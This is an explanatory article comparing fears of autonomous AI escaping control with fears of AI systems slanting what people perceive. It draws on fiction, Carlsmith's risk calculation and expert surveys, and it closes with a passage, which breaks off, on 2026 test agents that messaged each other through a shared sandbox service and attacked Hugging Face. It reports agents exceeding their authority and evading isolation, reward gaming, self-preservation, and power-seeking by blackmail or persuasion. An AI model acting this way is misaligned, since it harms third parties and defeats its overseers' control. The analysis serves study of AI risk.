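# Whether the main risk from AI lies in autonomous machines or in systems that shape what people perceive

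## Two accounts of what is dangerous about AI

Researchers, company heads and writers who warn of large-scale harm from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where the harm would come from. Some expect it from machines that act on their own, against the wishes of the people who run them. Others expect it from systems that shape what people read, see and come to believe. The disagreement matters because lawmakers, companies and research funders have limited time and money, and a safeguard against one danger may do nothing about the other.

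In one kind of case, an AI program breaks into another company's computers while working through a test set by its developer, though nobody told it to. Something like this happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another kind of case, the owner of a chatbot with many millions of users edits the instructions it receives before every conversation. By the next morning, its answers about immigration or an election lean a different way, but the page looks the same. Elon Musk's company xAI has made changes of this kind to its chatbot Grok.

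In the break-in, people had too little control over a machine, whereas the edited chatbot gave one owner a good deal of control over what other people heard. The break-in had an identifiable victim and date, and the company whose machine carried it out did not want it to happen. No single user of the chatbot can point to a loss, and the program did exactly what its owner wanted.

### The accounts and their terms

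The *autonomous-machine account* is the view that the main danger comes from AI systems that pursue unintended goals and that their operators cannot stop. It usually concerns *AI agents*, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line (a window for typing commands to a computer). An agent can book a flight by opening the airline's site, comparing fares, filling in the form and paying, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions about flights.

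People on this side fear *loss of control*, a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or the institutions that run on it. By this definition, a ministry that can neither work without its software nor change it has lost control, even if no machine ever disobeyed anyone. Loss of control need not be an *existential risk*, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For example, engineers might lose control of a program for a week and then shut it down.

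The *information-infrastructure account* is the view that the main danger is AI systems that select, rank or compose what people see, and so steer what they believe and do. Software called a *ranking system* does much of the selecting by scoring items such as posts or search results and showing the highest-scoring first. Suppose a feed gives one point for each like and five for each comment. A post with 100 likes and 2 comments scores 110. A post that started a quarrel, with 40 likes and 20 comments, scores 140 and appears above it. If the owner cuts the weight of a comment to one point, the scores become 102 and 60, and the order reverses without anyone writing, deleting or falsifying anything.

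Weights like these are part of a system's *default settings*, which are the standing instructions, training choices and ranking weights that an owner sets and a user normally never sees. The chatbot owner in the example above also changed a default setting.

The information-infrastructure account has two versions. In one, the owner of a system deliberately biases its settings. In the other, the owner only wants people to keep scrolling, and software that maximizes scrolling affects politics in ways nobody chose. The second version resembles the autonomous-machine account, because in both, software optimizing for a goal produces results its operators did not intend. But here the operators could switch the software off, though they would lose money by doing so.

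### The machine that rebels

Both accounts appeared in fiction and philosophy long before AI existed. In June 1863, Samuel Butler published a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. The letter argues that machines develop from simple ancestors, as species do, with people's use of them taking the place of natural selection. Butler adds that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which will be to machines what intellect has been to humans, and he predicts that humans will eventually become the inferior race.

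The machines in Butler's letter do not rebel, however. They have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice", and they treat people as people treat horses and dogs, on the whole kindly, because they need someone to feed, repair and build them. They gain supremacy through human dependence, as more people every day spend their lives tending them. The human author calls for war and for the destruction of every machine. He adds that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun and people have acquiesced in it. Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines* that Butler later worked the piece into his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

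Robots have killed people in fiction since the Czech play that gave English the word "robot", Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, of 1920. Its robots are artificial people that a factory makes for labour. When American workers smash them, people give the robots firearms, and governments then buy them as soldiers. One robot, Radius, says he wants "to be master over people". Soon the robots send a manifesto round the world, ordering one another to kill all mankind, preserve the factories, railways and mines, and then go back to work.

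In Čapek's play, the robots' makers, besieged in their house, argue about who is to blame, and their answers are still relevant. Dr Gall, the physiologist, confesses that he altered the robots' "irritability". Helena, the manager's wife, had begged him to, hoping that more human robots would not hate people, but they now hate "everything human". Busman, who keeps the accounts, objects that Gall altered only a few hundred, one in a million. He blames the number of robots, and says that demand, not management, controls the output. Alquist, the builder, blames profit and progress. Earlier in the play, the universities had petitioned for limits on production, but the shareholders refused and the armies wanted more robots. Čapek thus offers two explanations: the robots' hatred, which later films made familiar, and commercial and military competition, which doesn't require hatred.

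James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) shaped how many people picture dangerous AI. In it, a defence computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with machines, including one that looks like a man.

### The world behind the screen

The other tradition is about the fear of being enclosed in a world of illusion. Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian and probably the best-known advocate of the information-infrastructure account, traced it back much further than the fear of machines in *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023), a talk to a scientific conference. He pointed to Plato's prisoners, who take shadows on a cave wall for the world, to the demon that Descartes imagined feeding him false perceptions, and to Maya, the world of illusion in Hindu and Buddhist thought. He argued that AI could lower a "curtain of illusions" over humankind without people noticing.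 He offered social media feeds, where simple software chooses among things that humans made, as a small taste of this.

Harari also said that this danger differs from most of what science fiction writers had imagined, which gives them too little credit. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops* puts every person alone in an underground cell, where the Machine delivers food, music and lectures and shows the faces of friends on a glowing plate. Vashti, the main character, knows several thousand people but touches none of them. Her son Kuno begs to speak to her "not through the wearisome Machine". The plate does not transmit nuances of expression, but Vashti considers the general idea of a person good enough. Hardly anyone minds when the authorities abolish the respirators that allow visits to the surface. A celebrated lecturer tells his audience "Beware of first-hand ideas!" and recommends tenth-hand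 ones, which a writer in UnHerd has compared to what chatbots make out of older texts.

Forster is especially good on how people lose control. Each technician understands only his own part of the Machine, and nobody alive understands the whole. When Vashti's music develops a fault, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, threatens to complain to the Central Committee, and learns that such complaints must pass through the Mending Committee. After a while she hears the fault as part of the tune. When the beds stop arriving, a crowd suspects that somebody is trying to make himself king, but nobody is. Even the Central Committee only announces changes that it did not cause. "No one confessed the Machine was out of hand," Forster writes. This is loss of control in the full sense defined above, even though the Machine has no wishes.

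In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), there is no thinking machine, but somebody is in charge. The state conditions its citizens before birth and in their sleep, and keeps them cheerful with a drug, while a World Controller reads the books he forbids to everyone else. Unlike Forster, Huxley includes an owner who knows what he is withholding and thinks it is for the best. The edited chatbot resembles Huxley's case, while a feed that maximizes attention, with effects on politics that nobody chose, is closer to Forster's.

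*The Matrix* (1999) belongs to both traditions. As in *R.U.R.*, machines have fought a war against humanity and won. They then keep human bodies in pods and feed a simulated city into their brains by cable, a deception like that of Descartes' demon. In the film, the illusion comes after the conquest and keeps the prisoners quiet. Harari reverses this order. He says the makers of *The Matrix* were wrong to assume that AI would need physical access to brains, since mastery of language is enough to build the illusion. An AI with that mastery, he argues, need not send robots to shoot anyone because it "can get humans to pull the trigger". He gives no measurements for this in the talk, and social media users, unlike Plato's prisoners, can still close the app and ask a neighbour.

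### Is it like *The Terminator*?

People who work on loss of control worry about a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. Such a system needs neither the hatred nor the human shape that rebellious machines tend to have in films, and these researchers have put a surprising amount of effort into denying that they fear a film-style rebellion. A program whose only aim is to raise a factory's output, for example, cannot do so while it is off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. It would have the same reason if its aim were to cure a disease. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

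A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, collected some of the denials. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. His interviewer, Sam Harris, called the idea of spontaneously malicious robots a "cartoon fear". In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said that stories in which robots come to deeply loathe humanity had damaged the field, because listeners conclude that the whole subject is ridiculous.

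skluug's reply is that they have misremembered the film. In *The Terminator* a soldier explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat" and decided on extermination. In the 1991 sequel its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and Skynet fights back. That is self-preservation, and close to a textbook case of instrumental convergence. The machine that gives a speech about how loathsome humans are appears in *The Matrix*. skluug concedes that the time travel is silly and that the war is implausibly even, because a machine much cleverer than people would not leave them a sporting chance. On this reading the honest answer to "is it like *The Terminator*?" would be "worse".

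skluug correctly describes the motive given in the films' dialogue. Piper and skluug disagree about whether the comparison misleads an audience, and both argue from how they expect people to react. Piper expects ridicule, while skluug expects a famous film about machines exterminating humanity to help people grasp the stakes. Some prominent people have used the comparison in earnest. Fortune (2023), for example, reported that Musk had warned that AI might "go Terminator".

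Harari objects to the Terminator image for a reason unrelated to motive, which is that it makes people complacent. *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, by Gardels, quotes him calling it "completely misleading" in an interview after a September 2024 event. People see no robot uprising and decide that all is well, when Harari would have them look for "AI bureaucrats" instead. A tax lawyer alone on the savannah is weaker than any lion, he says, but inside the legal system the same lawyer is more powerful than all the lions together. AI systems likewise do not have to build factories and armies from nothing, because people are installing them in existing hospitals, schools and armies. People could unplug one program but not all of these systems at once, just as nobody could have unplugged the Industrial Revolution.

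Part of Harari's reasoning is out of date. He supported his point about institutions by saying that AI systems were brilliant in one narrow field and "idiots" outside it, and gave the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example. The agents that broke into Hugging Face less than two years later do not fit that description. But his point does not depend on AI systems being narrow. If anything, a more general system is easier to install in more places.

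People can also confuse the two accounts by accident, as skluug shows with an exchange over the work of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano had described AI systems that seek "influence". Dylan Matthews, in a Vox article whose headline said AI disaster would not look like the Terminator, took this to mean influence over people, by persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example. Matthews had unknowingly mistaken the autonomous-machine account for the information-infrastructure account, and he later thanked skluug for the clarification.

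### What experts made of the dominant stories

In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling asked 25 scholars in computing, social science, literature, education and AI ethics roughly how much room these stories take up in public conversation about AI. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) reports that the scholars described that conversation as having two poles, threat and a short-sighted "solutionism" in which AI fixes everything. The threatening stories were either spectacular, with a superintelligence taking over, or personal, with a machine taking somebody's job or safety. The hopeful ones were too optimistic or treated AI as magic. Asked about science fiction, the scholars named *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

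Several of them thought the emphasis was wrong. One said superintelligence is easy to talk about because the thought experiments are so vivid, but that this does not make it "where the greatest risk lies". Another expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator". Some observed that the films rarely show the designers and operators, so the story becomes human against machine and nobody asks who specified the system.

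Chubb and colleagues also list surveillance and privacy among the dominant themes, so the rebellious machine had not crowded out the other tradition. Interviewees brought up Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data for political campaigning. One scholar said that "a lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories," and the stories the scholars found missing were mostly duller than either account: stories about AI in farms, postal sorting and supply chains, and about what people might want from it.

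The study's authors acknowledge that they recorded what a small group of insiders believed the common stories to be, and did not count the stories themselves. The interviews also predate ChatGPT's release by more than two years. In one, a computer scientist dismissed talk of AI replacing people because no system could do "anything like what most humans can do". That was a fair description in 2020, but it has lost most of its force as a reason to set the autonomous-machine account aside, though the complaint about vividness still holds, since a danger can be both vivid and real.

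### Five meanings of "main risk"

The interviewee who doubted that superintelligence is the greatest risk did not say what they meant by "greatest", and people who argue about the "main" risk from AI seldom define that word either. It has at least five meanings here, and the answer can depend on which one is meant. Comparing two specific events shows this. In one, the owner of a popular chatbot biases its political answers. In the other, AI agents copy themselves out of their developer's computers and nobody can shut them down.

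| "Main" as in | What to compare | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | The chance that it happens at all | The tilted chatbot |
| Soonest | The date | The tilted chatbot, since owners have already done it |
| Most severe | The harm in the worst case | The runaway agents, if the worst case is extinction |
| Hardest to reverse | The chance of undoing it afterwards | It depends how far each one goes |
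| Most neglected | Present effort, set against the stakes | People disagree |

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a ranking of the two risks, but the ranking depends almost entirely on the probability assigned to extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tilted chatbot is 95 percent likely within ten years and that runaway agents have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. One percent of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, and it is hard to think of an electoral effect that would outweigh that. But if the chance of extinction is one in a billion, the same calculation gives eight expected deaths. Because nobody can measure that probability directly, much of the dispute is about whether the steps towards loss of control are plausible.

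Both accounts include harms that are hard to reverse. Extinction is permanent, but an agent that escapes and is brought back under control within a week may do less lasting damage than a system that slants what people perceive for twenty years. The owner of a chatbot can restore its old instructions in a minute but cannot rerun an election that the chatbot influenced. If Harari is right that people inside a good enough illusion would not notice it, they would have no reason to try to escape.

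Neglect describes what people are doing about a danger, so it can change while the danger stays the same. skluug called rogue AI one of the most neglected problems of its time, while many of the scholars interviewed by Chubb and colleagues thought that superintelligence already took up too much of the conversation. Both can be true, because skluug compared the effort people put into the problem with the possible loss of everyone, and the scholars compared superintelligence's share of the discussion with everything else AI was already doing.

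## The argument that AI systems could escape human control

People who expect a catastrophe from runaway AI usually argue for it step by step. The wording varies from writer to writer, but most versions contain these claims:

1. People build AI systems that are highly capable and pursue goals over long periods.
2. Some of these systems have goals that differ from what their makers intended.
3. Resources and continued operation help with most goals, so the systems have a reason to seek both.
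4. The systems get an opportunity to act, because people have given them tools, money or access to computers.
5. People fail to correct them in time.
6. The result is a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover.

None of the steps requires a machine to be conscious. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step needs its own evidence. A program that cheats at a computer game is evidence for the second step but not for the fifth.

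### From a wrong goal to a reason to seek power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the fullest accounts of the argument. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI safety. He expects people to build the systems in the argument's first step because software that can make and carry out plans is useful for many jobs. Companies already sell AI agents that do some of this, but it is unclear how capable the agents will become.

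A system can end up with the wrong goal in at least two ways. In *specification gaming*, it does what its designers rewarded rather than what they wanted. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled, crashing and catching fire, because that earned the most points. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) also describes a harmful case outside games. A healthcare screening system from 2019 judged how sick patients were by predicting what their care would cost. Because less money is spent on Black patients' care, the system rated them as less sick than white patients, even when they had more chronic illnesses.

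In *goal misgeneralization*, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. Suppose designers train a robot to leave buildings, and every exit in the training buildings has a green door. The robot may learn to look for green doors instead of exits, and nobody will notice until it goes through a green door into a cupboard. Hadshar found strong evidence for specification gaming, but the examples of goal misgeneralization were few and open to interpretation. She also cites an experiment in which more capable programs departed further from the intended goal than less capable ones, sometimes very suddenly.

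The third step is instrumental convergence, illustrated earlier by the factory program that has a reason to stay switched on. Staying on is an *instrumental goal*, an intermediate aim that serves another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he also argued that high intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith illustrates the second point with a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would not lead it to conclude that it ought to win.

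*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's argument that humans would be in danger because they "consist of useful resources (such as conveniently located atoms)". Carlsmith thinks people would be in danger even without this, because they might get in an AI system's way or compete with it for resources.

However, a system will not necessarily seek power just because power would be useful. A program whose only goal is to finish today's translations gains nothing from controlling a data centre next year. A system needs longer-term goals to have a reason to seek power, and it must understand fairly accurately what power would do for it to act on that reason. In 2023 Hadshar found strong theoretical arguments that some systems would seek power, but no public example of one doing so against its makers' wishes. She interviewed six researchers, who all worked on existential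 risk from AI, and no sceptics, and called the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive". Three years after her review, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and there is now more evidence about unauthorized action by AI systems.

### Why people might fail to stop it

A system that sought power could pursue it in many ways. Carlsmith's list includes paying, persuading and blackmailing people and developing new technology, and he notes that a system could also gain power peacefully by selling goods and services. Persuasion is one of several means to power in this argument, whereas in the information-infrastructure account persuasion itself is the danger.

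Carlsmith does not assume that such a system would win. Early failures would frighten people, who might recall products, pass laws or agree on international bans. People have held back from dangerous technologies before. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have mostly avoided human cloning.

These corrections could fail if AI capabilities rose too quickly for people to learn from the early accidents. Competition could also prevent them, since a company that makes its system safer but slower may lose customers to one that doesn't. Finally, a system with long-term goals would have a reason to behave well until misbehaviour was likely to succeed, so a clean record would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a bridge or an aircraft. Such a system might also try to stop people from repairing the damage it caused, which a leaking reactor does not do.

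The last step of the argument depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki separate human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can no longer influence where civilization goes. It is harder to argue that AI would cause extinction, because the argument has to explain why no one would survive when people live in many places and can adapt. Carlsmith's version requires only permanent disempowerment, which might also come about slowly, without a takeover.

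### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. His premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that can plan and understand what power would do for them.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
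|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
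| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The arithmetic is right, and Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the premises.

Because the six numbers are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the total. A reader who raises the third premise from 40 to 80 percent gets 10.3 percent, and one who also gives the fifth premise 80 percent gets 20.6 percent. A reader who leaves the third premise at 40 percent but trusts people to contain the damage, and so gives the fifth premise 10 percent, gets 1.3 percent. Raising the last premise to 100 percent has little effect, bringing the total to only 5.4 percent.

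The two premises at 40 percent therefore leave the most room for disagreement. On the third, Carlsmith expects perfect safety to be very hard, but thinks training and monitoring may make systems safe enough in the situations they encounter. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of disempowering all of humanity. He acknowledges that these estimates are uncertain. His low and high figures for the premises give overall probabilities of about 1 percent and 40 percent, and he says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

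### How multiplying can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, but this is hard to imagine properly. When estimating the fifth premise, a reader should picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and the usual precautions have failed. Humanity's chances look worse in that world than they do today, so a reader who forgets to adjust will get an overall probability that is too low.

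Another reason long chains can lower the total is that people rarely call anything 99 percent certain. Ten steps at 80 percent each come to 11 percent, and twenty come to about 1 percent, although splitting a claim into smaller pieces does not make it less likely. Yudkowsky has called this the "multiple stage fallacy". The premises may also leave out other routes to the same result. Scientists might, for example, build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his result as a lower bound and says he would probably add a percentage point or two.

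The same method can make the total too high. If someone overestimates the probability of each of the six premises by 10 percent, the product is 77 percent too high. This could easily happen to a person whose friends all worry about AI, and Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about it are heavily selected for worrying. He also suspects detailed visions of the future like this one are generally wrong. Estimating a single overall probability doesn't remove the problem, because a vivid story can lead people to overlook how many separate things would have to go wrong.

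As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which gives 4.6 percent overall. The agreement with his estimate from the original six premises is weak evidence, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of those six.

### What researchers estimate

In surveys, AI researchers usually estimate the overall risk without first estimating the probability of each intermediate step. The research group AI Impacts runs the largest of these surveys, which it began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, describes its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

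AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median rose to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the answers were 1 percent or lower and a quarter were 25 percent or higher, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

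That is a little strong, since many researchers agree that the risk is too large to dismiss. In the newer survey, 51 percent gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10 percent. The surveys are good evidence that this worry extends well beyond a few activists, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. Only about 10 percent of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and its researchers think the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

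Small changes in a question's wording also affect the answers a great deal. The respondents' answers pointed to 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but to 2098 as the year when all occupations could be automated. The two events sound nearly the same, and nobody has fully explained the 56-year gap. Expertise in machine learning may not help much with such questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

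The bigger problem for the autonomous-machine account is that the survey question covers more than loss of control over machines. A researcher who imagines a dictator using obedient AI to rule forever could also answer 10 percent. The survey's 10 percent therefore can't confirm Carlsmith's similar estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a narrower question. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The question includes mass killing by people who misuse AI but excludes a takeover in which most people survive.

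Estimates of existential risk from AI can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5 percent among the audience at a Harvard event before it began, presumably in part because worried people are more likely to attend. Polling language models doesn't solve this problem. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models and got a median of 10 percent, with loss of control as the most common explanation. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating their training data, which may include the surveys.

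Individual experts disagree just as widely. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers university in Gothenburg put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80 percent in a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others polled called the evidence very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a number. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes his caveat that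 "nobody knows how to estimate it."

Optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI seem to differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, rather than in their values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found this pattern in *Why They Disagree*, which used language models to break down arguments about AI from a popular interview podcast into their premises. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects gradual development in which defences keep up with new dangers, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine. Both consider extinction unacceptable. If they differ over how AI will develop and how well people can control it, evidence on those questions should in principle be able to change their minds.

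### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, offer the best-known alternative forecast. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

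*AI as Normal Technology* bases this forecast on a distinction between the invention of a technology, the products built with it, and its spread through society. For instance, a new language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Programmers then have to adopt the editor, and companies have to change how they work before they get the full benefit. In a later talk, Narayanan stressed the big gap between models and products and argued that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. Progress in the laboratory can therefore be fast while hospitals and banks change slowly.

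If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the argument for loss of control is weakest at the fourth and fifth steps. They argue that people will not give an AI system control over anything important until it has proved reliable on smaller jobs. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this instruction too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its makers would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and want society to rely on resilience against many kinds of failure instead of on making every model safe.

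This works well against a clumsy system that follows instructions too literally. But a system that understood what its developers were looking for could pass the small tests and misbehave later. Carlsmith worries about this case. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can study and solve. They may be right, but their argument from slow adoption doesn't show that developers can solve it.

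Slow adoption also offers little protection against accidents at the companies that develop AI. A developer can give its newest system tools, computing power and a network connection on the day it finishes training, years before most institutions adopt anything similar. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the attack did not depend on hospitals or banks adopting them.

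In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view and the superintelligence view as rival worldviews, each of which can seem almost true by definition to the people who hold it. They were puzzled that readers had adopted their view after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, since they had never based it on a single model. By the same logic, one impressive model would not refute it. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but the reason for the essay's popularity has no bearing on whether it is true.

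### What the Karlsruhe review found

In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined how well academic writers support their claims about AI escaping control. The researchers, all at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, searched two large academic databases in September 2024. They kept 81 peer-reviewed papers from the 233 results, and at least two people read each paper.

Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to machine consciousness or self-awareness, often without showing how a machine could acquire either. One predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Others calculated probabilities of catastrophe, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesses look objective and their authors look like "experts" on the future.

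The reviewers' main complaint is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, server farms, investment and politics on which AI development depends, and only one addressed the interests and power of the big technology companies. In that paper, Leggett argued that people have already built an out-of-control machine, namely a corporate market that manipulates individuals better than any human could. His argument is closer to the information-infrastructure account than to the other 80 papers.

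The criticism about consciousness doesn't apply to Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't depend on AI being conscious. The review also didn't cover his report or Bostrom's book, because it included only journal articles and similar papers. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that much of this debate takes place in books, reports and blogs. A conclusion could still be true even if many people have argued badly for it in academic papers.

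Their point about numbers applies to Carlsmith, although he warns readers at length about his own figures. Their point about infrastructure also applies, and it could change the estimate in either direction. AI systems run on chips and in data centres owned by a few companies, which can switch the systems off. But those companies also earn money by keeping the systems running, and they compete to release new ones. Any probability for the fifth premise is therefore partly a guess about how those companies will behave.

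### Is a small probability enough?

Many people who find all these estimates doubtful still think that the danger warrants action. The philosopher Huw Price defends this position in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. If AI could kill everyone, Price argues, the standard should be far stricter than NASA's. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

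By that standard, the 5 percent risk Carlsmith originally estimated is half a million times too high. Even if he overestimated the danger by a factor of a thousand, the risk would be one in 20,000, still 500 times the limit. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who want to disregard the danger.

An obvious objection is that anyone could then demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. Price accepts that this is a problem for extremely small probabilities, but says the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

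His reply relies on the kind of expert estimate that Bareis and colleagues distrust. But their doubts don't help the other side much, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is below one in 10 million.

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies, for example, would give those companies more power over everyone else. Price's principle is a good reason to pay for research, testing and monitoring, which cost little compared with the possible loss. It can't settle whether to stop development, because stopping, or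 leaving AI to a few companies, has drawbacks and dangers of its own. By the same principle, even a small chance that the owner of an AI system could gain permanent control over what people believe would deserve attention.

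## What AI agents did without authorization in 2026

Within two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, all disclosed that agents they were testing had targeted real organisations or people. All three were measuring how well the models could hack, and had switched off some of the public versions' safeguards to see the models' full ability.

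Incidents like these can support only some steps of the argument that people could lose control of AI. An agent that breaks into a company may have a goal its makers did not intend, or it may exceed its authority in pursuing the intended one. In either case, people are still in control if they can stop it. The later steps of the argument need further evidence, such as agents that resist correction or seek power that would outlast the task.

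### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

Two reports on the Hugging Face break-in came out on August 26, 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the attack and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why, using about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company did not pay them, but it set the dates they could cover and could remove confidential details.

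OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test made up of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and bring back a string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment that should have had no internet access. About 95 percent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

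Some of the exercises appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of them have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the exercises the agents later discussed with one another came from that group. Agents given an impossible exercise and a large computing budget kept trying other things.

The sandboxes shared an internal service for downloading software. On July 8 an agent assigned an impossible exercise noticed traces of other agents there, worked out that it could leave them messages, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but by July 13 about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

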